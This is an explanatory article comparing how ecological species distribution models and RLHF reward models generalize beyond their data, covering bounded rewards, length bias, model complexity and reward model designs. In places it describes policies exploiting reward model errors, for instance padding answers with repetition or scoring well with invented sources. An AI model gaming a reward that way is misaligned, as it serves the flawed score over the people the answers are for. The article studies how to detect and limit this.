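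These results may overstate how much the sigmoid helps in general, because the unlimited run failed so badly. Fu and colleagues also tried four language models on a second dataset. With PPO, the sigmoid prevented a collapse in two of them and helped a third, but made little difference for Qwen3-4B-Base, which was stable without it. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to each prompt, the results were weaker. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 68 percent to 52 without the sigmoid and to about 62 with it. Qwen3-4B-Base ended slightly higher without the sigmoid, at 84 percent against 81.

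The sigmoid helps PPO more than GRPO, which suggests that it did more than correct extrapolation errors. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. GRPO has no critic, so it gains less from keeping rewards small. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid barely improves the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is keeping the policy good for longer, which makes it easier to stop training at a reasonable time.

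Some direct evidence indicates that extreme scores were the unreliable ones. The reward model's predicted preference matched the judged win rate up to about 80 percent and became too optimistic beyond that. An 80 percent preference corresponds to a score lead of only 1.4 points. The sigmoid there still has 64 percent of its maximum slope, so training still rewards the policy somewhat for entering the unreliable region.

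### What a bound cannot correct

Bounding the reward also limits how far training can move the policy. If all rewards lie between 0 and B, the optimal policy's KL divergence from its starting point is at most B/β. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, use this limit to justify treating B as a safety setting. But the limit can be very loose. Fu and colleagues used β = 0.005 with rewards between 0 and 1, which allows a KL divergence of 200.

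Wang and colleagues prove that, among rewards between 0 and B, the best choice gives B to every answer whose true reward is above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold equals the average true reward that the resulting policy achieves. In one of their examples, the starting policy gives a politically slanted answer 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent of the time, and the user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With β = 1, training on those values raises the neutral answer's share to only 23 percent, while training on rewards of 0 and 3 raises it to 69 percent.

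A threshold reward is flat above the threshold, so the policy gains nothing from extreme scores. But the proof assumes that the original scores are the user's true values. If the reward model mistakenly scores an answer with invented sources above the threshold, that answer gets the full reward of B, the same as an excellent one.

The sigmoid has a similar weakness, because it keeps the answers to each prompt in the same order. It has no effect in best-of-n, since the highest-scoring answer stays the highest. In training, it reduces the reward the policy gains from large mistakes, but with a weak enough KL penalty the policy still ends up at the highest-scoring answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, accordingly lists bounded rewards among the ways to control optimization, not the ways to make a reward model more accurate.

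### Plotting the score past the edge of the data

Ecologists check extrapolation by plotting a response curve: they vary one variable, hold the others fixed and watch what the model predicts past the edge of the training range. Developers can do the same with a reward model, although they can't change the length of a text without changing something else in it. One way to do it for length is as follows:

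1. Choose about a hundred prompts, each with an ordinary answer of 300 words.
2. Write longer versions of each answer, for instance at 500, 800 and 1,300 words, that add only repetition. Write a second set that adds useful detail.
3. Score every version and subtract the score of the original answer to the same prompt.
4. Plot the average difference against length for each set, and mark the longest answers in the preference data.

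If the curve for repetition rises past that mark, the policy can gain by padding its answers. If it levels off, length alone offers little further reward. If both curves rise equally, the reward model is probably responding to length rather than the content of the extra words. Repeating the test with and without headings would produce a plot over two features, as in the privet comparison, and could reveal a problem that appears only when the features are combined.

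Fitting a curve of score against length to existing answers takes less work but is less reliable. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. The score rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. Extrapolating from short answers alone would therefore have greatly overestimated the preference for long ones. But the curve mixes the effect of length with the effects of everything else that differs between short and long answers, and it covers only lengths that occur in the data.

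A flat average can also hide a bias. A reward model in the same study, built on Qwen2.5-7B, correctly ranked 81 percent of pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, but only 57 percent of pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. Retraining it to remove the fitted length curve changed these figures to 74 and 66 percent and left overall accuracy almost the same. Policies trained on the retrained model's choices wrote answers averaging 174 tokens instead of 254 and won more length-corrected comparisons.

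A response curve shows what the reward model predicts for longer answers, but human judgments are needed to find out whether people would prefer those answers. The curve also covers only the features someone chose to vary, while training can change many features at once.

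## Model complexity and transfer in ecology

Many ecologists believe that complex models describe the sampled region better than simple ones but transfer worse. The trout and forest tests described earlier support this view, since random forests did better near their training data than far from it. If the same held for reward models, a developer might want to choose a simpler reward model even when a more complex one scores higher on held-out judgments. Since 2010 ecologists have tested the claim on toads, trees, birds, seals and simulated species. The results conflict, partly because "complexity" means several things.

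### What makes a model complex

In *What do we gain from simplicity versus complexity in species distribution models?* (2014), Merow, Smith and colleagues describe complexity by the shape of a model's response curves and by the number of predictors and parameters behind them. A model can be complex in at least four ways:

- **Flexibility of each response.** A straight line in temperature can only rise or fall, and a quadratic can turn once. A curve built from many pieces can have several peaks.
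- **Number of predictors.** A model may use three climate variables or thirty.
- **Interactions.** The effect of one predictor may depend on another, as when a species tolerates more heat where there is more rain.
- **Type of algorithm.** A regression uses only the terms that the ecologist writes down, while decision trees find thresholds and interactions on their own.

A model can be complex in one of these ways and simple in another. A step function with many small steps needs far more parameters than a straight line but can make almost the same predictions. Averaging many complex models can smooth out their individual irregularities, and adding many simple models together can produce a complicated curve. A study that counts predictors and a study that compares algorithms may therefore reach opposite conclusions without contradicting each other.

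### Why flexibility could hurt transfer

One reason is that, outside the training range, noise in the data causes larger prediction errors in a flexible model than in a simple one. In the earlier example of five judged answers with lengths from 100 to 500 words, suppose each measured quality has an independent error with standard deviation s. The standard error of the fitted prediction is then as follows.

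| Fitted curve | At 500 words | At 800 words |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.77s | 1.6s |
| Quadratic | 0.94s | 6.4s |

The extra term adds little error at the edge of the data and much more 300 words beyond it. But the line has a fixed error, because the true curve in that example bends. At both lengths, the quadratic has the lower expected squared error if s is below about 0.31, and the line does if s is above that. In this example, predicting outside the data increases the error from choosing the wrong model but doesn't change which model is better at a given noise level.

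The ranking reverses only if the flexible model learns something that is useful in the sampled region and misleading elsewhere. For example, surveyors may have visited some valleys and skipped others, or a species may be missing from an area because of past logging. A flexible model can reproduce such patterns by combining climate variables that happen to vary in the same way. Its predictions then improve for nearby held-out plots, which share the pattern, but get worse in a region with a different history. Merow and colleagues add that including interactions between variables makes a model vulnerable to new combinations of their values.

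Bell and Schlaepfer (2016), in *On the dangers of model complexity without ecological justification in species distribution modeling*, simulated species with known responses to climate and fitted models of varying complexity to them. Models predicted poorly in new climates when their form didn't match the process that generated the data, and the predictions of overly complex models also varied more. Neither problem showed up in tests on independent data from the training region. A model that is too simple can also have the wrong form, so this result doesn't show that simpler models always transfer better.

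### The cane toad models

Elith and colleagues' study of cane toads, which introduced the MESS novelty measure, is also one of the clearest demonstrations that smoothing a model can change how it transfers. The toad is still spreading, so a place without toads may be unsuitable, or they may not have reached it yet.

Elith and colleagues fitted 24 models with four methods: generalized linear models, generalized additive models, boosted regression trees and MaxEnt. For each model, they compared the toad records with a set of other places, such as surveyed places without toads, random points from all of Australia, or random points from the area that toads could have reached by then. In most models they gave more weight to isolated records, because records were densest around the original release sites.

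They fitted the two most flexible methods in a standard version and a smoother one. Boosted regression trees add small decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. The standard version had at least 1,000 trees, and the smoother one used only the first 150 to 200. MaxEnt in this study built each response from hinges, which are flat on one side of a threshold and sloped on the other, like the ReLU units described earlier. It chooses the weights w of these hinges to maximize

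average log-likelihood of the records − m · Σ bⱼ|wⱼ|

where bⱼ is a preset penalty for hinge j and m is the regularization multiplier. A larger m removes the bends that improve the fit only slightly. The default is 1, and the smoother version used 2.5.

The models then predicted where toads could live in a much warmer Australia. Elith and colleagues took a moderate forecast for 2050 and tripled the changes it projected, which raised mean annual temperatures by 2.8 to 5.4 °C. Since nobody can observe toads in that climate, they compared the predictions with those of a physiological model, which calculates when adult toads can be active and whether ponds stay warm and full long enough for tadpoles to develop. The physiological model uses no records of where toads live, yet it predicts their current range well.

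The table shows the models that use weighted records, the standard climate variables, and comparison points from the reachable area. Agreement is the correlation between each model's predictions and those of the physiological model.

| Model | Cross-validated AUC | Agreement, current climate | Agreement, future climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized linear model | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Generalized additive model | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
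| Boosted trees, standard | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Boosted trees, smoother | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| MaxEnt, default | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| MaxEnt, multiplier of 2.5 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Increasing MaxEnt's multiplier raised future agreement from 0.30 to 0.78 but slightly lowered the cross-validated AUC, from 0.82 to 0.79. Anyone choosing between the two versions by AUC would have kept the default. Agreement in the current climate was nearly the same for both, so it didn't predict the difference either. The generalized linear model, the simplest of the six, ranked in the middle.

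Smoothing raised the future correlation by 0.03 to 0.48 in all seven pairs of models that differed only in smoothness. Elith and colleagues also converted the physiological predictions into presence and absence and measured how well each model separated the two. By this measure, smoothing helped in all three MaxEnt pairs but in only one of the four pairs of boosted trees.

Across all 24 models, cross-validated AUC had correlations of −0.2, 0.3 and −0.2 with three measures of future agreement. The second is a measure of dissimilarity, so higher AUC was weakly associated with worse agreement on all three. AUC isn't strictly comparable between models with different comparison points, which could hide a real relationship. But the six models in the table share the same points, and among them the correlation between AUC and future agreement is about −0.1.

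The standard models went wrong because of a gap in the records. The data contained no toads from the far north of the Northern Territory, a hot and humid area where local reports suggest that they do live. Random comparison points from that area made it look as if people had searched there and found none. The standard models learned from this that suitability drops at high temperatures, and in the warmer climate they extended the drop across northern Australia. The smoother models kept the main trend without the drop. A flexible reward model might make a similar mistake if the few very long answers in its training data all came from a weak policy, learning that great length is bad when the answers were actually bad because of the policy.

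Elith and colleagues take their result as a warning that extrapolation amplifies errors from unrepresentative data, not as a case against complexity. Even the smoothed temperature curve is wrong at some temperatures, since it implies that toads could survive any amount of heat. They also judged the predictions against another model rather than observed toads, and chose the amount of smoothing by eye, from plots of the response curves.

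Drawing absences mostly from places where the physiological model ruled out breeding also helped. A generalized additive model's agreement with the physiological model's future projections rose from 0.62 to 0.70, and the additive model correctly marked the far north as suitable today. Part of the gain in agreement is circular, because the physiological model supplied both the absences and the projections used for comparison.

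### Evidence from other species

In the largest direct test, models of intermediate flexibility did best. Brun, Thuiller and colleagues (2020), in *Model complexity affects species distribution projections under climate change*, fitted more than 100,000 models to 34 European tree species, using four algorithms at three levels of flexibility, with 3 to 12 predictors and ten degrees of correlation among them. They tested the models on blocks of environments left out of training. Performance peaked at 10 or 11 predictors, close to the maximum tested, so there was little sign that using many predictors hurts transfer.

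More flexible models predicted that the trees would lose more of their current ranges by 2061 to 2080. Models with strongly correlated predictors also predicted greater losses, although the correlations barely affected accuracy in the blocked test. Models with good test scores could therefore still give very different forecasts.

García-Callejas and Araújo (2016), in *The effects of model and data complexity on predictions from species distributions models*, found that a model's computational complexity didn't predict how well it forecast species distributions under climate change. They applied eight kinds of model to virtual species and ranked the models by this complexity, or how fast an algorithm's work grows with the size of its input. Five of the eight, including random forests and generalized additive models, performed about equally well. The properties of the data mattered more, and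 species with geometrically complicated distributions were harder to predict with every kind of model.

This is compatible with the toad result. The amount of work an algorithm does is only loosely related to how sharply its fitted curves bend, and Elith and colleagues changed the curves while keeping the algorithm the same. García-Callejas and Araújo give good reason to doubt that some algorithms transfer badly just because they are elaborate, but they didn't test whether more regularization helps a given algorithm transfer.

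In *Flexible species distribution modelling methods perform well on spatially separated testing data*, Valavi, Elith and colleagues (2023) fitted models to 171 species from six parts of the world, some with only 12 records. They tested the models on surveyed sites, first in a random split and then in separate spatial blocks. In the blocked test, an ensemble of five carefully configured models (a penalized regression, a generalized additive model, MaxEnt, boosted trees and a random forest) most often had the highest AUC. When the ensemble came first, it had a higher AUC than any of its five members. But every method came first for at least a few species.

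Valavi and colleagues also tested interactions separately by fitting boosted trees and MaxEnt with and without them. The average differences were small and not statistically significant. Boosted trees did slightly better with interactions and MaxEnt slightly worse, possibly because the interactions in MaxEnt were too complex for species with few records. The boosted trees could use interactions only for species with more than 50 records.

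Even a very large model can continue to outperform standard methods in a new area. Dinnage and Warren, in *A Niche in the Machine*, tested TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on millions of synthetic data sets. It takes a new data set as input and makes predictions in one pass, without training on it. They fine-tuned it on about 141 species and compared it with standard methods on 226 species from the same collection that Valavi and colleagues used, so the two studies aren't independent.

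| Model | AUC, all training records | AUC, no training records within 10 km |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, fine-tuned | 0.762 | 0.699 |
| TabPFN with balanced samples, not fine-tuned | 0.728 | 0.679 |
| MaxNet, a version of MaxEnt | 0.732 | 0.683 |
| Boosted trees | 0.724 | 0.680 |
| Random forest | 0.727 | 0.678 |
| Generalized additive model | 0.717 | 0.656 |

All the methods lost between 6 and 9 percent of their AUC. The fine-tuned model lost slightly more than most but still had the highest AUC. But ten kilometers is a mild separation, and the second column covers only the 185 species with enough data left. AUC varied more by region than by method. Without the separation, the fine-tuned model's AUC was 0.82 in Switzerland but at most 0.66 in Canada.

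The fine-tuned model's predicted probabilities transferred much less well than its rankings. Dinnage and Warren regressed the actual outcomes on the predicted log-odds, which gives a slope of 1 if the differences between predictions are the right size. The model's average slope was 1.1 with all training records and about 2 with the 10-kilometer separation. By their definition, a slope of 2 means the real differences in log-odds were twice as large as predicted, although they interpret a high slope as a sign that the model exaggerated the differences. The average may depend on a few extreme species, since the generalized additive models had an average slope of −3.3. A similar change of scale would matter for a reward model, because the scale of the scores determines how far training moves the policy at a given KL penalty.

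Results from animal tracking are less encouraging. *Temporal and spatial transferability in telemetry-based dynamic species distribution models* (Wilson, Trathan and colleagues, 2026) uses tag data from ten species of seabirds and marine mammals in the Southern Ocean. It combines eight algorithms with three ways of choosing comparison points, for 24 configurations, and tests each one 85 times on a year left out of training and 42 times on a different population. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when animals appear most often where the model predicts good habitat.

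Tree-based methods did best on new years, averaging 0.77 to 0.79 when the comparison points came from the whole area of the tracks. On new populations, no configuration averaged above 0.36, and each scored below zero in at least 21 percent of the tests. A linear regression ranked below the tree-based methods on new years but above all of them on new populations, where it had the third-highest median score. The claim about complexity predicts this reversal, but the evidence is weak because the scores on new populations were all so poor and many of the differences were within the margin of error.

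Two of the eight algorithms include extra terms because an animal's successive locations tend to be close together. When comparison points came from the whole area, these two algorithms' scores on new years did not fall as conditions became more novel, while the tree-based methods' scores did. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the extra terms account for clustering that a model would otherwise attribute to the environment. If so, the added complexity improved transfer here because it was in the part of the model that describes how the data arose. The choice of comparison points mattered even more. When the points came from close to each recorded location, six of the eight algorithms had average scores below zero on new years.

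### Matching complexity to the purpose

Merow and colleagues argue that no single level of model complexity suits every study, and that ecologists should choose the level based on their purpose and data. They disagreed among themselves on many points, so the paper often presents the cases for simple and complex models side by side.

A complex model is a reasonable choice for mapping a well-sampled region, because the reasons the predictions are right don't matter much for that purpose. Researchers can also use one to find new hypotheses. A simple model is better for testing one particular hypothesis, because a complex model can spread the effect of one variable over several correlated ones. Simple models are also safer when there are few records, though a flexible method with strong constraints may do as well.

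Merow and colleagues advise checking every response curve for biological plausibility when extrapolating, whatever the type of model. Even a plain regression can wrongly place the limit of a species' tolerance where the data end if the data cover only part of the species' range. Merow and colleagues also recommend comparing the maps from a simple and a complex model and, if the maps differ, finding out which feature is responsible. A developer could do this with two reward models by reading the answers they rank most differently.

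### Models built on causes

The species distribution models described so far are correlative, except for the physiological model of the cane toad. Correlative models infer a species' needs from where it occurs. A mechanistic, or process-explicit, model calculates a species' distribution from causes such as frost damage, growth or dispersal.

A causal, or mechanistic, model should transfer better than a correlative one for two reasons. First, it relies less on indirect variables such as elevation, whose link to the cause differs between regions. Second, laboratory experiments can cover conditions that the species doesn't yet meet in the wild. If a future summer falls outside the range of the species records but within the range of the laboratory measurements, the mechanistic model can interpolate, while a correlative model has to extrapolate. Both advantages depend on including the processes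 that matter and measuring them well.

As of 2023, ecologists had rarely tested whether adding ecological processes to a range change model improves its predictions for a different period. In *The predictive performance of process-explicit range change models remains largely untested*, Uribe-Rivera, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues (2023) found 29 types of process-explicit model in the literature, only nine of which had been tested this way. Those tests covered dispersal and population dynamics, but not physiology, evolution or interactions between species. They found no study that measured whether process-explicit models keep their accuracy better than simpler ones when applied to a new period.

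Fordham, Bertelsmeier and colleagues (2018), in *How complex should models be?*, fitted models to the ranges of 20 British breeding birds around 1970 and compared their forecasts with the ranges around 2010. Models that added dispersal and population dynamics tended to predict more accurately where the ranges would shift, but simpler models were at least as good at predicting how much each range would grow or shrink. The more complex models lost their advantage in predicting shifts when they also included a fixed map of past land use, although the same map improved the simpler models.

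A later study, *Paleorecords Reveal Biological Mechanisms Crucial for Reliable Species Range Shift Projections* (Van der Meersch, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), compared five correlative methods with two mechanistic models under much larger changes in climate. It used them to reconstruct where five European tree species had lived over the past 12,000 years and checked the results against fossil pollen. The climate early in that period differed from the 20th-century climate about as much as the climate forecast for this century does. One mechanistic model calculates when a tree's leaves, flowers and fruit develop and how much frost and drought damage them, and the other tracks the tree's carbon and water.

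The mechanistic models tended to do better in the most unfamiliar climates. This might be because they describe causes or because their parameters came from measurements instead of maps. To separate these explanations, Van der Meersch and colleagues also fitted versions of the mechanistic models to the trees' present distribution, as one would fit a correlative model. They conclude that describing the mechanisms explicitly makes a model more robust.

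The two mechanistic models are fairly complex, with about 30 and 80 parameters. In the original versions, though, measurements or biological knowledge constrain most parameters separately, so fitting can't adjust a frost damage parameter to reproduce a gap in the survey. The number of parameters seems to matter less than how freely they can fit the peculiarities of one data set.

For a reward model, the closest equivalent would be to check directly for what makes an answer good, for instance by running its code or looking up its sources. This works for some tasks, but nobody has a mechanistic account of what makes advice or prose good.

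### Tuning on separated data

The evidence suggests that constrained flexible models usually transfer better than either very simple models or unconstrained flexible ones, but it doesn't support the general claim that complex models transfer worse. Brun and colleagues found this advantage directly, and in the toad study the smoothed versions of the flexible methods did better than both their standard versions and the plain regression. The trout study is an exception, since the simplest of its five models transferred best.

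Modelers have to choose how flexible a model should be by testing it on data well separated from the training data. A random split would have favored the default MaxEnt over the smoother version, and Bell and Schlaepfer's tests within the training region did not reveal the problem at all. Blocked cross-validation, which leaves out whole regions or environments, at least penalizes a model for learning local patterns. Wilson and colleagues tuned their machine-learning models this way, leaving out all the data from several animals at a time.

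Dinnage and Warren fine-tuned one copy of TabPFN for ordinary prediction and another for prediction at a distance, then tested both on species that neither was trained on. With the 10-kilometer separation, the distance-tuned copy had an AUC of 0.717, compared with 0.707 for the other. This small gain came with slightly worse calibration across the full set of species, where the average slope was 2.2 for the distance-tuned copy and 1.9 for the other. A developer who tunes a reward model on held-out policies should therefore check the scale of its scores as well as its ranking of answers.

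Separated tests leave less data for fitting the model. Merow and colleagues recommend three sets, one to fit the model, one to choose its settings and one to measure the final accuracy. If each set has to consist of whole regions or policies, a small data set may not have enough of them for all three. Separated tests also cannot reveal a gap that is present in all the data. No held-out block could have corrected the toad models' response to heat, because none of the blocks contained a toad from the hot north. Local reports and knowledge of the toad's physiology revealed that error.

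## Reward model size, architecture and regularization

The developer of a reward model must decide how flexible to make it and how to constrain it. The main choices are how large a pretrained network to start from, how to get a score from that network, and how to train it. A choice that hardly affects accuracy on familiar answers can greatly affect accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

### Larger networks and simple features

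A reward model starts from a pretrained network, and training on human comparisons only adjusts its parameters. A larger network can therefore give the reward model better features for computing the score, and the extra parameters don't necessarily make the score change more sharply between similar answers.

Suppose a large network's hidden state represents whether an answer includes the necessary caveats, and a small network's doesn't. The large network can fit the annotators' choices with a score that rises with that feature. The small one has to combine length, formatting and stock phrases, which works only as long as these correlate with caveats. The large network therefore has a simpler rule, even though it has more parameters. This may partly explain why larger proxy reward models allowed more optimization before the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

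*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that smaller models rely more on length. Rafailov and colleagues trained open Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two similar methods, which fit a policy directly to comparisons without a separate reward model. The trained policy still implies a score for every answer, and they tried to predict that score from the answer's length alone. Length explained much more of the variation in scores for the smallest model than for the other two. The smallest model also began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it.

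At every model size, length also explained more of the scores when the KL limit was tight. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that limited capacity, whether from few parameters or a tight KL limit, makes a model extrapolate from simple features. If so, constraining a model can make it depend more on a superficial cue. However, the implied score adds up a term for every token, so it can grow with length even if the model has learned nothing about length itself. The result may therefore be weaker for ordinary reward models.

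A larger model also needs enough data or regularization to benefit from its size. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models from Gemma with 2 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion, and tested them on RewardBench, whose prompts and answers differ from the training data.

| Training | Comparisons | 2 billion | 7 billion | Difference |
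|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 400,000 | 68.2% | 76.3% | 8.1 |
| Standard | 40,000 | 64.5% | 68.2% | 3.7 |
| Regularized | 400,000 | 71.5% | 79.5% | 8.0 |
| Regularized | 40,000 | 69.5% | 78.3% | 8.8 |

With standard training, the larger model lost more than half of its lead when the data was cut to a tenth, but with the regularization explained below, it kept the whole lead. Gemma and Mistral differ in more than size, so we can't tell from the table how much of the lead comes from the extra parameters. Size doesn't predict scores well across model families. In the same study, a regularized reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 87.0 percent, while an older one with 34 billion scored 82.7 percent.

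### Scores from a policy's own probabilities

The standard reward model has a scalar head, a last layer that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. DPO does without this layer. Its reward follows from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison:

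r(chosen) − r(rejected) = β ln[π(chosen|x) / π₀(chosen|x)] − β ln[π(rejected|x) / π₀(rejected|x)]

DPO puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy π on it. The trained policy is also an implicit reward model, in which an answer scores highly if training made it more probable. The factor of three million calculated earlier, for a lead of 1.5 points with β at 0.1, is an increase of only about 8 percent per token when spread over an answer of 200 tokens.

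*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) left open how well policies trained with the method it introduced generalize compared with policies trained on an explicit reward. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared explicit reward models with the implicit ones this method produces. They trained both kinds on each of three preference datasets, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and tested them on held-out data from the same dataset and on five other datasets. The two kinds did about equally well on held-out data from the same dataset, where the explicit model won 52 percent of the comparisons. On the other datasets the explicit model won more than 90 percent, though the implicit models' average loss of accuracy was only 3 percent.

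The explicit reward model also led to better results in training. Lin and colleagues had a small Gemma model write new answers, used a reward model to pick the better ones, and trained the Gemma model on those choices for two rounds. Its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1 percent to 13.9 percent with the explicit reward model and to 11.1 percent with the implicit one.

### Why rewording confuses an implicit reward model

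The two kinds of model can share the same network, data and loss, so it is not obvious why one should transfer better. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, by Noam Razin and colleagues, traces the difference to how each model learns from a comparison. If training changes only the scalar head, one step on one comparison changes the score of a new answer in proportion to

h(new) · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)]

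where h is the hidden state. The new answer's score rises if its hidden state is more like the chosen answer's than the rejected one's. The exact words don't matter except through the hidden state.

An implicit reward model's scores depend directly on the specific words in an answer. Suppose the training data prefer the one-word answer "Yes" to "No", and the test compares "Sure" with "Never". A scalar head can rank the new pair correctly because "Sure" has a hidden state similar to that of "Yes". DPO training makes "Yes" more probable relative to "No" but leaves the odds of "Sure" against "Never" unchanged, so the implicit model scores the two new words equally. Razin and colleagues prove this for one-word answers when the hidden states stay fixed.

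With longer answers, an implicit reward model can prefer the wrong answer instead of scoring the two as tied. Words that fit in the same place compete for probability, so a training step that makes one phrase more probable can make its synonyms less probable. In one experiment, the chosen answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100 percent, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2 percent.

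That experiment used only eight different answers, so it shows the effect in an extreme form. The study also included reward models trained from six language models on ordinary chat or mathematics data. The table gives the average percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Scalar head | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Familiar | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
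| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Familiar | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The proposed mechanism fits the results for changed wording, most clearly in mathematics, where the implicit models' accuracy dropped from nearly perfect to nearly chance. But after training on chat data, implicit models did 10 points better than explicit ones on mathematics and code. They also did better there than on familiar chat answers, so something about those test pairs must have suited them. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. Lin and colleagues saw no such reversal, possibly because the datasets they used for their shifts were mostly chat and summaries.

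Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do badly because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They trained implicit and explicit models to recognize routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models reached 99.3 percent accuracy on new graphs, slightly higher than the explicit models, but could not produce a single correct route.

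A developer who wants to use DPO can still train a separate reward model with a scalar head to judge the policy's new answers. The extra training seems worthwhile when those answers will differ from the training data mainly in wording and style. The developer would have to test both the separate model and DPO's implicit reward model for a move from chat to mathematics.

### Writing reasons before scoring

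A generative reward model keeps the language model's text output and uses it to rate an answer in words or numbers, often after writing out some reasoning. In the simplest version, the score is the probability that the model outputs "Yes" when asked whether an answer is good. Razin and colleagues found that their main conclusions about scalar heads also held for this version.

Neither design won overall in an older comparison, published by Yang and colleagues in 2024. Two versions of GPT-4 acting as judges scored 85.9 and 85.1 percent on RewardBench, and the best scalar model with 8 billion parameters scored 87.0. GPT-4 was better on difficult chat comparisons, scoring about 75 percent to the scalar model's 68, but its two versions scored only 87 and 83 percent on reasoning, where the scalar model scored 92. GPT-4 was not trained on the same preference data as the scalar model, so the comparison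 doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong et al., 2026) reports a more controlled comparison, but of value models instead of reward models. A value model, or critic, reads an unfinished answer and predicts how likely the policy is to finish it correctly. A scalar critic outputs this prediction in one pass through the network. The paper's generative critic writes an analysis of the problem and the partial solution, then gives a whole number from 0 to 10.

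They argue that written reasoning helps because it adds steps to the calculation. One pass through a transformer performs a fixed number of steps in sequence, and widening the network doesn't add any, but some value functions probably need more. Consistent with this, scalar critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters all had similar errors and varied a lot between random seeds. Generative critics had lower errors at every size, and their errors fell as the models grew.

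Shan and colleagues then took critics trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested them on sets that were less and less similar to it. The errors below are mean squared errors for predictions between 0 and 1.

| Test problems | Shift | Scalar critic | Generative critic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | None | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| Easier mathematics | Mild | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
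| Harder mathematics | Moderate | 0.052 | 0.025 | 53% |
| General science | High | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

The generative critic's advantage over the scalar critic grew from a fifth to about half as the problems became less familiar. But the scalar critic's error did not grow steadily, and it was lowest on the harder math problems. The policy probably fails most of those problems, so a low prediction is usually correct.

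The critics also differed in ways other than reasoning. The generative critic's prompt included the policy's size and average success rate, and the critic's training began with reasoning written by GPT-5. Removing the size and success rate from the prompt raised the error only from 0.051 to 0.058. Shan and colleagues consider the initial training useful but not necessary.

Better predictions led to a slightly better policy. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.9 percent with the generative critic and 50.4 percent with the scalar one. The generative critic used about 2.1 times as much compute per training step.

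These results support generative reward models only by analogy. A value model has to predict what a particular policy will do next, and GPT-5 did this poorly without training, with an error of 0.129. Language models are much better at judging finished answers without special training. Judging finished answers may take fewer steps of reasoning, so a generative reward model might have less of an advantage over a scalar one.

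### Keeping the text-generation loss

Developers can also change how they train a reward model, whatever its design. These changes are meant to make the model's scores more accurate, whereas the bounded rewards described earlier limit how much a policy gains from high scores.

The regularization that Yang and colleagues propose is called GRM, for generalizable reward model. A scalar head starts with random weights. Early in training, the comparisons can therefore push the hidden state toward whatever suits the random head and damage features from pretraining. GRM keeps the original text-generating layer next to the scalar head and trains both on the same hidden state:

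loss = (1 − α) × comparison loss + α × text loss

The version that worked best uses the text loss −log σ(β log π(chosen|x)), which is small when the network gives the chosen answer a high probability. This loss requires the hidden state to stay useful for writing text while it becomes useful for scoring.

The table shows the percentage of pairs that reward models based on Gemma 2B ranked correctly. HHH-Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgments of chatbot answers. Each cell gives the result with 400,000 training comparisons, then with 40,000.

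| Training | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network frozen, only the head trained | 63.8, 63.9 | 66.4, 68.6 | 69.5, 68.2 |
| Standard | 72.1, 68.8 | 73.4, 70.3 | 71.2, 69.1 |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8, 69.9 | 76.8, 72.2 | 73.7, 71.1 |
| GRM | 73.2, 71.5 | 79.8, 78.7 | 73.4, 73.0 |

With the full data, GRM gained 1.1 points over standard training on familiar answers but 6.4 and 2.2 on the unfamiliar ones. With a tenth of the data, it gained 2.7 points on familiar answers and 8.4 and 3.9 on the unfamiliar ones. A developer who tested only on familiar answers would have seen a small part of the benefit.

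Freezing the network preserves the pretrained features, but it gave the worst accuracy in every column, and using ten times as much data hardly helped. The pretrained features alone were not enough to predict people's preferences. This resembles the result for European trees, where models of intermediate flexibility did best.

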